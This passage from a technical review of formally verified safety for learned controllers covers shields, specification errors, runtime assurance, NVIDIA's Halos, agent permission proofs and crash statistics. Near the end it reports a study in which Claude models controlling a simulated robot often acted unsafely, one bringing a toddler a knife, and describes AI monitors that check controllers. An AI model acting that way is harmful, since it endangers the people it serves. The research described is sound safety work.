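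*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) shows how easily testing can miss this problem. A simulated robot had to reach a target using distance sensors. One set of rules kept it from hitting obstacles. To prevent loops, another barred it from repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. If the robot stays in one place long enough, the second set may bar every action that wouldn't lead to a collision.

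Kim and colleagues varied how many steps the rule covered and how finely it distinguished between actions. With a memory of 100 steps and a coarse grid of actions, the shield found no permitted action in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a much finer grid, this happened in none of the 500. A formal check still proved that the finer version was unrealisable, meaning that the robot would have no permitted action in some situations. As with the 300 recorded emergency stops, 500 episodes without a failure can rule out only fairly common failures.

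The program that runs this check may never finish if a formula can refer back to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues identify a class of formulas for which the program always finishes. In these formulas, the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter for the rules. The loop rule qualifies because it covers a finite number of regions and steps. However, the approach assumes deterministic movement, so it excludes effects like random gusts of wind.

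The richer specification also helped the robot do its job. For one well-trained policy, a shield that only prevented collisions cut them from 3% to zero and left the success rate at 87%. Adding the loop rule raised success to 90%, because the robot no longer moved back and forth in front of obstacles. When the shield also chose the permitted action closest to the policy's choice, success rose to 92%. In a harder test, where the policy itself received no distance readings, about 1% of episodes with the full shield still ended in a collision, because some obstacles lay between the sensor beams. Kim and colleagues also list the time needed to compute a substitute action as an open problem.

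Krasowski and Althoff had no such proof for their maritime rules. They tuned the time limits by hand so that the ship could obey the rules. For instance, the ship detects an encounter early enough to finish the turn before an emergency begins. They suggest that a theorem prover could confirm that the chosen limits work, but expect the proof to be difficult because positions and speeds are continuous.

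### Whether people can understand the formulas

A realisable specification can still be wrong, so someone has to check that it means what its writers intended. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. They asked 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to read specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag, played on a grid. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win the game, whether it allowed the team to lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

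Each participant received instructions and practice questions, then judged 30 cases. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performers earned another $25. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have got about 50%.

Participants tended to call specifications valid, so most of their errors were in the dangerous direction. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering all the other plans that the rules allowed.

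People familiar with formal methods did better on average, but their scores varied widely, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English or presenting them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English version. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore not the only difficulty.

A professional reviewer could probably do better than the participants in this experiment, who were all new to the task. The reviewer would have more time, better knowledge of the system and software tools. But the specifications in the experiment were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and the opposing players never moved, so rules for a busy junction would be much harder to judge.

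Earlier studies summarised by Siu and colleagues found better results on easier tasks. Students taking a course on formal specification correctly interpreted 89% of symbols in the specification language Z, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. In studies of linear temporal logic, students and researchers made many mistakes translating English into formulas but tended to do well translating formulas into English. A safety review requires working out everything a formula allows, which is harder than explaining what the formula says.

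Specialists can also overlook small mistakes in their own formulas that reverse the meaning of a rule. In a 2021 paper reprinted in Krasowski's thesis, the test for a possible collision contains "≤" where the accompanying text requires "≥". As written, the test would detect only distant collisions and miss imminent ones. The 2024 paper has the correct sign, so this was probably a printing error.

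*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson et al., 2020) warns that formal guarantees may give inexpert users an unwarranted sense of security. The results of Siu and colleagues suggest that the warning applies to some experts too.

### Shared rule libraries

Engineers make fewer mistakes of this kind if they can reuse formulas that others have checked. Maierhofer and colleagues publish their motorway rules online and invite lawyers and developers from other countries to contribute. Many of their predicates, such as whether one car is in front of another, can appear in several rules. The maritime rules are also public, with their numbers separate from the formulas, so a user can change a time limit without rewriting the rule.

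*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a larger collection of 111 German rules for motorway driving, formalised in a project with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. Because many legal terms are vague, the project team wrote two versions of each rule, one to detect when a driver has definitely obeyed it and one to detect when a driver has definitely broken it. For following distance, a gap of two seconds might count as definitely safe and a gap of half a second as definitely too small, with anything in between left undecided. A safety layer could enforce the first version, and an investigator could use the second to identify clear violations.

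A library can also reduce errors in turning formulas into software. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) states each rule abstractly, then uses a theorem prover to verify the precise definitions of its terms. The theorem prover also generates the code that monitors the vehicle, which avoids the risk of introducing a mistake by programming the formula by hand.

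Sharing specifications also spreads their mistakes. If every shipping company used the rules that have a gap for ships 4° off the bow, two of their ships could approach each other and both fail to give way. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises earlier formalisations, including the motorway rules, for too little verification. But a widely used library would justify more thorough checking than a single company could afford.

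### Specifications inferred from demonstrations

Another way to avoid writing formulas by hand is specification mining, in which a program infers them from recorded behaviour. For a car, the program might look for a formula that is true of recordings labelled safe and false of those labelled dangerous. This can save work when experts can easily recognise good behaviour but find it hard to describe.

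The result may be difficult to interpret. Siu and colleagues quote a mined formula that combines three statements, one of which is

G[470,491](z < 1.69).

This formula requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. A reader can see the requirement but not why those numbers matter, or whether they would still be right in another situation. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None of the papers had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

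A program that treated all the motorway recordings as examples of good driving would learn that following too closely is acceptable, because more than a third of the vehicles did so. It would learn nothing about making way for emergency vehicles, because that situation never arose in the recordings. Mining is therefore better suited to estimating numbers within a rule that people have already chosen, such as how sharply a ship usually turns to give way, than to discovering which rules matter for safety.

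### Translation by AI

Language models can now draft formulas from legal text and write the proofs a safety layer needs. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* treats extracting specifications from legal language as a main line of research, alongside formalising rules by hand. Translating rules into formulas should therefore take much less work, and most of the effort will shift to checking the formulas.

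Translating a large rule set correctly requires very high accuracy on each rule. If an AI system had a 99% chance of translating each of 111 motorway rules correctly, and its errors were independent, the chance that the whole set was correct would be only about 33%. At 99.9% per rule, it would be about 89%. An accuracy score also depends on the reference translations, which may be wrong or reflect only one reading of a vague law.

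Different checks catch different errors. Take the rule that a car waiting at a red light must stay stopped until the light turns green:

G( waiting_at_red ⟹ (stopped U green) ).

The operator U means "until", and in standard temporal logic it also requires the second event to happen eventually. If the light is broken and stays red forever, the car cannot satisfy the formula. A realisability check that allows for broken lights would find this error automatically. A weaker form of "until" fixes it by letting the car wait indefinitely.

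That check would not catch a formula that is too permissive. Suppose the AI system translated "never cross the line on red" as

F( red ⟹ ¬crossing_line ),

with F ("at some moment") where it should have used G. A single moment at which the light is green satisfies this formula, so the car could then run every red light. The specification is easy to satisfy and would pass a realisability check. But if engineers tested it on a recording of a car that passes a green light and then runs a red one, the formula would accept the recording and reveal the mistake.

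Engineers can also ask two AI systems to independently translate a rule into a formula, then use a solver to find a situation in which the formulas give different results. A person then only has to decide what the rule requires in that situation, for example whether a car may enter a junction while a pedestrian is still crossing. This method misses an error if both systems misread the law in the same way.

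Siu and colleagues make similar suggestions for human reviewers, such as showing example runs alongside a specification or asking which of several specifications is valid. They did not test these ideas, but their reanalysis of an earlier study gives some support for using examples. Participants in that study, who judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula, did better than those in the capture-the-flag study, who had to consider all possible runs. The comparison is rough because everyone in the earlier study had some training in temporal logic and chose between two answers instead of three.

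A program could also search for situations that no rule covers. For the maritime rules, it could check every combination of angles and speeds that leads to a collision and list those in which neither ship has a duty to act. This would take little computation and would find the gap at 4°. Someone would still have to decide which ship should turn, and other ships would have to follow the same rule.

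## What companies and certifiers accept instead

A company that wants to sell a machine with a learned controller has cheaper options than a safety proof. It can add a simple monitor and an emergency stop, or collect enough operating hours to show that accidents are rare. A proof is worth the extra cost only if it prevents enough further harm or wins enough further approval.

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 driverless forklifts in use for ten years. With an ordinary monitor, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $5 million, so the manufacturer can expect one. Suppose also that half the risk comes from bad control decisions and half from people the cameras miss. A verified safety layer can prevent only the accidents caused by bad control decisions, so it saves about $2.5 million. For a fleet of 50, the saving falls to $125,000, which might not pay one specialist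 for a year. These figures are invented, but any company would have to ask how many identical machines the proof covers and how much of the risk it addresses.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is the practice of monitoring an untrusted controller and switching to a trusted one when the system approaches a limit. In a report for NASA, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, divide research on safe machine learning into building monitors that enforce safety rules and verifying the learned system itself. Runtime assurance belongs to the first group. For the braking car, it would work like this:

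1. A monitor measures the gap and the speed several times a second, ideally with its own sensor.
2. A switching rule compares the measurements with a limit. While the car is within the limit, the learned policy drives.
3. When the car reaches the limit, a fallback controller takes over and brakes.
4. Once the gap is comfortably large again, the policy gets the controls back. This gap is larger than the one that triggers braking, so the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

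A shield that replaces unsafe actions does much the same, and a company can base its switching rule on a full proof. A company that skips the proof leaves out some or all of these parts:

- a proof that the fallback controller can still prevent an accident from every state in which the switch might happen;
- evidence that the model behind the limit includes everything the machine can do;
- a proof that the fallback controller itself works as intended;
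- protection during training, if the monitor runs only on the finished machine.

One of van Wesel and Goodloe's example safety rules requires a car to stay at least 10 m from the vehicle in front. If that vehicle has stopped and the car's monitor checks the gap every half second, braking at 10 m prevents a collision only at speeds up to about 7.8 m/s. At 10 m/s, the car may have only 5 m left when the monitor reacts, and it then hits the vehicle at about 7 m/s. Tests at 5 or 6 m/s would not reveal this problem, but calculating the stopping distance would.

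Even without a proof, runtime assurance makes testing much more informative. Suppose a company wants no more than one serious accident per 100,000 hours. To show directly that it meets this target with 95% confidence, it needs about 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of continuous operation by one machine. But if the policy triggers the fallback controller only once per 100 hours, that controller can fail once in 1,000 uses and still meet the target. About 3,000 staged emergencies without a failure would demonstrate that, which take 50 hours at one minute each.

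This shortcut assumes that the staged emergencies resemble real ones and that the monitor detects every real emergency. The second assumption fails if the policy and the monitor use the same camera and it misses a pedestrian.

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a system that takes over from the pilot and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In this case, the untrusted controller is the human pilot. In 2023, agents trained with reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported that they never had to during the dogfights. A test programme will evidently accept a learned controller without a proof about its decisions if a trained person can take over, though some systems, such as delivery robots,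 have no pilot on board to do so.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware, software and inspection services for robot safety. Its first user is Agility, whose humanoid robot Digit works in factories and warehouses. Agility is building parts of Halos into Digit's system for detecting people.

NVIDIA describes one Halos application in detail. It uses cameras mounted around a workplace to supplement a robot's own sensors:

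1. Neural networks track people and vehicles in the camera images and report events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor checks for conditions that make the networks unreliable, including dimmed lights, blocked cameras and lost connections.
3. Another program combines events from several cameras, discards late ones and passes on those with a high enough confidence.
4. A decision program tells the robot to stop, to change speed, or to switch its onboard safety system on or off. It runs on a part of the chip with its own power and clock, isolated from the main AI computation.

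NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift often slows down sharply because its sensors mistake cargo and walls for obstacles. When the forklift is inside and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision program mutes the onboard safety system. The program switches the system back on as soon as a worker enters or conditions for the cameras get worse. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, inspected this safety concept.

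In this example, the decision depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the forklift is inside, whether anyone is in the area, and whether the cameras are working. Only one of the eight combinations of answers should mute the onboard system. An engineer can check all eight by hand, so a formal proof would add very little.

Wrong answers from the networks are a bigger risk. If they miss a worker in an otherwise normal image, the decision program mutes the forklift's own protection while someone is standing nearby. The monitor in step 2 may not help, because nothing about the image is unusual. The confidence threshold in step 3 could also hold back a real warning, depending on how the developer sets it. A proof about the forklift's movements would rely on the same cameras, so it would leave most of this risk in place. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an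 industry contributor's article in EHS Today, argues against giving AI such a role at all.

NVIDIA writes that in the trailer example, safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", but gives no accident or productivity figures. At the launch, the software was in early access, and TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the main components for certification readiness.

Halos appeals to customers because they can reuse components that have already been assessed and concentrate on their own application. NVIDIA's inspection lab, which has more than 40 member companies, checks how a customer has integrated these components. The customer then takes the lab's certificate to an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides on the final certification. A verified safety layer offers less to reuse, since the model and the set of safe states are usually specific to one type of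 machine.

Liang (2026) interprets Halos as an attempt to control the route to market for robots (*Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*). This is plausible because NVIDIA also leads work on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and on a forthcoming standard for AI in such systems. NVIDIA's route relies on isolated hardware, redundancy, monitoring and inspection, so a robot maker that follows it has little reason to also pay for a proof about a learned controller.

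### Proofs about software permissions

NVIDIA does use formal proof in another product, OpenShell, which runs AI agents that write code and use networks. NVIDIA lists formal verification of the agents' permissions among OpenShell's components. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes how automated solvers can help when a long-running agent's permissions change.

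Suppose an agent asks for wider access to a company's files. The solver searches for a request r that satisfies

allowed_by_new_permissions(r) ∧ ¬allowed_by_company_limit(r).

If no such request exists, the new permissions stay within the company's limit. If one does, the solver returns it as an example, so a person can see exactly what the change would let the agent do. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, November 2026) announced a move to Cedar, a language in which a program can always settle such comparisons. Rules about the order of events are planned but not yet available.

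A permission system suits formal proof because its rules are exact. OpenShell enforces them outside the agent's own process, so nothing the AI model writes can change them. The proof also doesn't depend on a model of the physical world, which conditions such as a wet road can make inaccurate. One tool can serve any number of agents. The proof establishes which actions an agent's permissions allow, though the agent can still do harm with those actions. *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?*, an August 2026 note by NVIDIA researchers, raises the possibility of using the same approach for robots. A proof for a robot arm would need a model of the arm's movements and surroundings in addition to the rules.

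### Crash statistics

A company with a large fleet can also cite its safety record as evidence. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a record counts crashes from any cause, including bad decisions, missed pedestrians, worn brakes and programming errors, while a proof covers only the causes in its model.

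Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 1,080 over this distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Random variation would typically change Waymo's count by no more than 27 in either direction, which puts the true reduction between about 79% and 85%. The choice of comparison is a more serious source of error, since crash rates vary with roads, weather and the age of the car.

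Deaths are too rare for such a precise estimate. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which would mean about 3.2 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with that average rate would have one death or none about 17% of the time by chance. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because many US road deaths happen on rural roads.

Software updates make the problem harder. To show with 95% confidence that a new version is no deadlier than the national average, a company would need its fleet to drive about 250 million miles without a death. At 5 million miles a week, this would take almost a year, and the company would probably have replaced the version by then. Even if the new version's death rate were 82% below the average, there would be a 42% chance of at least one death during the test. Problems would show up sooner in injury crashes. At the rates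 assumed above, the fleet would have three or four a week, so the company would probably notice a doubling within a month or so.

A company can combine the records of old and new versions only if it has reason to think the update did not make the cars more dangerous. It can check this by replaying difficult situations in a simulator, but the result depends on the simulator and on which situations the company chooses.

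An average can also hide a problem in unusual conditions. If work zones account for 1% of a fleet's crash risk, a fault that doubles the danger there raises the overall crash rate by only 1%. California's regulator barred Waymo's cars from freeways because of how they behaved around closures and patrol cars, despite their good overall record.

Statistics are least useful for a new machine, because a company can collect them only by running the machine around people. A proof can be ready before the first delivery, and it covers rare combinations of speed and distance as fully as common ones, provided the model includes both.

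### What the standards credit

Safety standards often set failure targets too low to demonstrate by operating the finished machine. The third of the four safety levels in IEC 61508 requires a continuously operating safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. A maker with 100 robots running day and night would need 34 years without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Engineers therefore calculate hardware failure rates from data on individual parts and follow prescribed software development methods.

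NVIDIA describes the isolated part of its chip as capable of the third level. This is useful evidence that the decision program will keep running correctly when other hardware fails, but a buyer cannot learn from it how often the camera networks fail to detect a worker.

Most established standards allow for a learned controller because they focus on the protective functions around it. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, which apply however the robot chooses its movements. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. Newer documents address AI directly, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that contains guidance but no binding requirements. NVIDIA's lab uses the technical report, among other documents, to inspect Digit. In 2024, the European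 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning systems that assist or work alongside people.

| Text | Reinforcement learning | Formal proof | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), road vehicles | No specific rules | Recommended at the two highest risk levels | No specific rules |
| ISO 10218 (2025), industrial robots | No specific rules | Not required | No specific rules |
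| IEC 61508 (2010), electronic safety systems | No specific rules | Recommended at levels 2 and 3, highly recommended at level 4 | Advice against software that reconfigures itself, above level 1 |
| EASA guidance (2024), aviation | Left for later guidance | One possible form of evidence | Excluded, since approval covers a fixed model |
| EU Machinery Regulation (applies from January 2027) | Covers "self-evolving" behaviour in general | Not required | Allowed within a defined task and movement space |

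When formal proof is only recommended, a company gets credit for providing one but can usually choose other methods. Manufacturers of conventional aviation software have a stronger incentive because DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard, lets a formal proof replace some of the tests they would otherwise have to run. A similar rule for learned controllers would give companies a direct financial reason to buy proofs.

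The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour never act beyond its defined task and movement space. The movement space is a set of positions, so this part of the rule is close to a specification that a safety layer can enforce.

The regulation could therefore create a need that provably safe reinforcement learning meets better than ordinary testing. A manufacturer can't test in advance what a machine will learn a year later in a customer's factory. A verified layer would keep the machine inside its movement space whatever it learned, as long as the model remained accurate. But few manufacturers may want machines that keep learning after delivery, because they can train an improved policy in a simulator, test it and send it out as an update. This also gives the certifier a fixed product to examine.

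### Whether testing and monitoring are enough

ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Industry*, a 2024 survey, argue that evidence from testing can never be strong enough on its own. Tests and simulations examine individual runs, so they can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. A formal proof covers every run that the model allows. ter Beek and colleagues promote formal methods and want universities to teach them more widely, but their logical point is sound. They also recommend using proof alongside testing, not in place of it.

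*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) makes a similar case for learned robot controllers, which on their own lack behavioural guarantees and are hard to interpret. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford also call for more thorough safety frameworks. They worry that efforts to align AI with human values fall dangerously short in robots.

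Recent tests support that concern. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood its surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often robots would fail in everyday use. But a company relying on the text tests would have badly overestimated the robot's safety.

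A proof that the robot never hits anyone would not have prevented this either, because handing over a knife involves no collision, but a monitor that is itself an AI model might have. In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models as robot controllers on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots, and found generally high rates of harm. Huang then added a second AI model that reviews the task, each action and each irreversible operation, with camera images for context. This reduced harm for all six controllers, largely preserved their ability to complete tasks, and took little extra time.

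Such a monitor can judge situations that nobody has turned into a formula, and it needs no equations of motion. However, its mistakes have no proven limit, and it may fail on the same image as the controller. It is therefore better suited to catching harms that a specification omits than to replacing a verified rule against collisions.

Companies have good reason to accept tests and monitors for a slow warehouse cart that can stop within centimetres, because failures are rarely fatal and the company can learn from them. Accepting them is harder to justify for a chemical plant controller, where one failure could kill many people and no operator could safely collect failure statistics. A proof of the controller's decision logic is very valuable in that setting, especially if the plant measures temperature and pressure directly instead of inferring them from camera images.

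Formal methods can also help a company that never completes a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a formal version of the company's software kit for agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, value this as a way to find faults but warn that it does not show the code is correct. For many companies, finding faults with little effort may be enough, so formal methods could become common even if full proofs do not.

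### Where full proofs have paid

Railways are one of the well-known successes of formal methods, according to the survey by ter Beek and colleagues. Paris's driverless Métro line 14 opened in 1998 with safety software that engineers had proved correct against its specification. The main danger on such a line is easy to state, for instance as a rule that two trains must never occupy the same section of track. The operator knows the layout and decides which trains may enter, and equipment on the track and the trains reports each train's position. Stopping is almost always safe. Platform doors keep passengers off the rails, so the model doesn't have to predict what pedestrians will do.

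Railways also had commercial reasons to pay for proofs. Signalling software can stay in service for decades, and a supplier can adapt it for other lines. European railway software standards highly recommended formal methods for the two highest safety levels, so proofs counted directly towards approval.

Two industrial contributors to the survey describe similar advantages elsewhere. At ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing computer chips, engineers verify models of how a machine should behave and automatically generate equivalent code from them. At Amazon Web Services, automated proofs show that properties hold for all users, storage areas and networks, which are too many to test individually. In both cases, the proofs mainly cover software or configurations that the company can describe exactly, and their cost is spread over expensive machines or many customers.

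Learned controllers usually fail to meet several of these conditions. Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that engineers turn to machine learning when a system must adapt to new situations or when its behaviour would be too complicated to write by hand. A legged robot on rough ground fits this description, and the same complexity makes it hard to model the robot and compute its safe actions. If the robot also works among people, its safety depends on cameras and on predictions of human behaviour. Its maker may change the motors or the payload within a year. No standard yet provides for easier approval when a maker supplies a proof.

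Some learning controllers could rely on a safety system that has already been formally verified. On a railway with verified signalling, for example, a learned policy could choose the train's speed between stations to save electricity, while the existing protection system stopped the train from entering an occupied section. The railway would need to show that the policy could not interfere with the protection system and that the train's braking still matched the protection system's model of it, but it would not need a new proof each time it retrained the policy.
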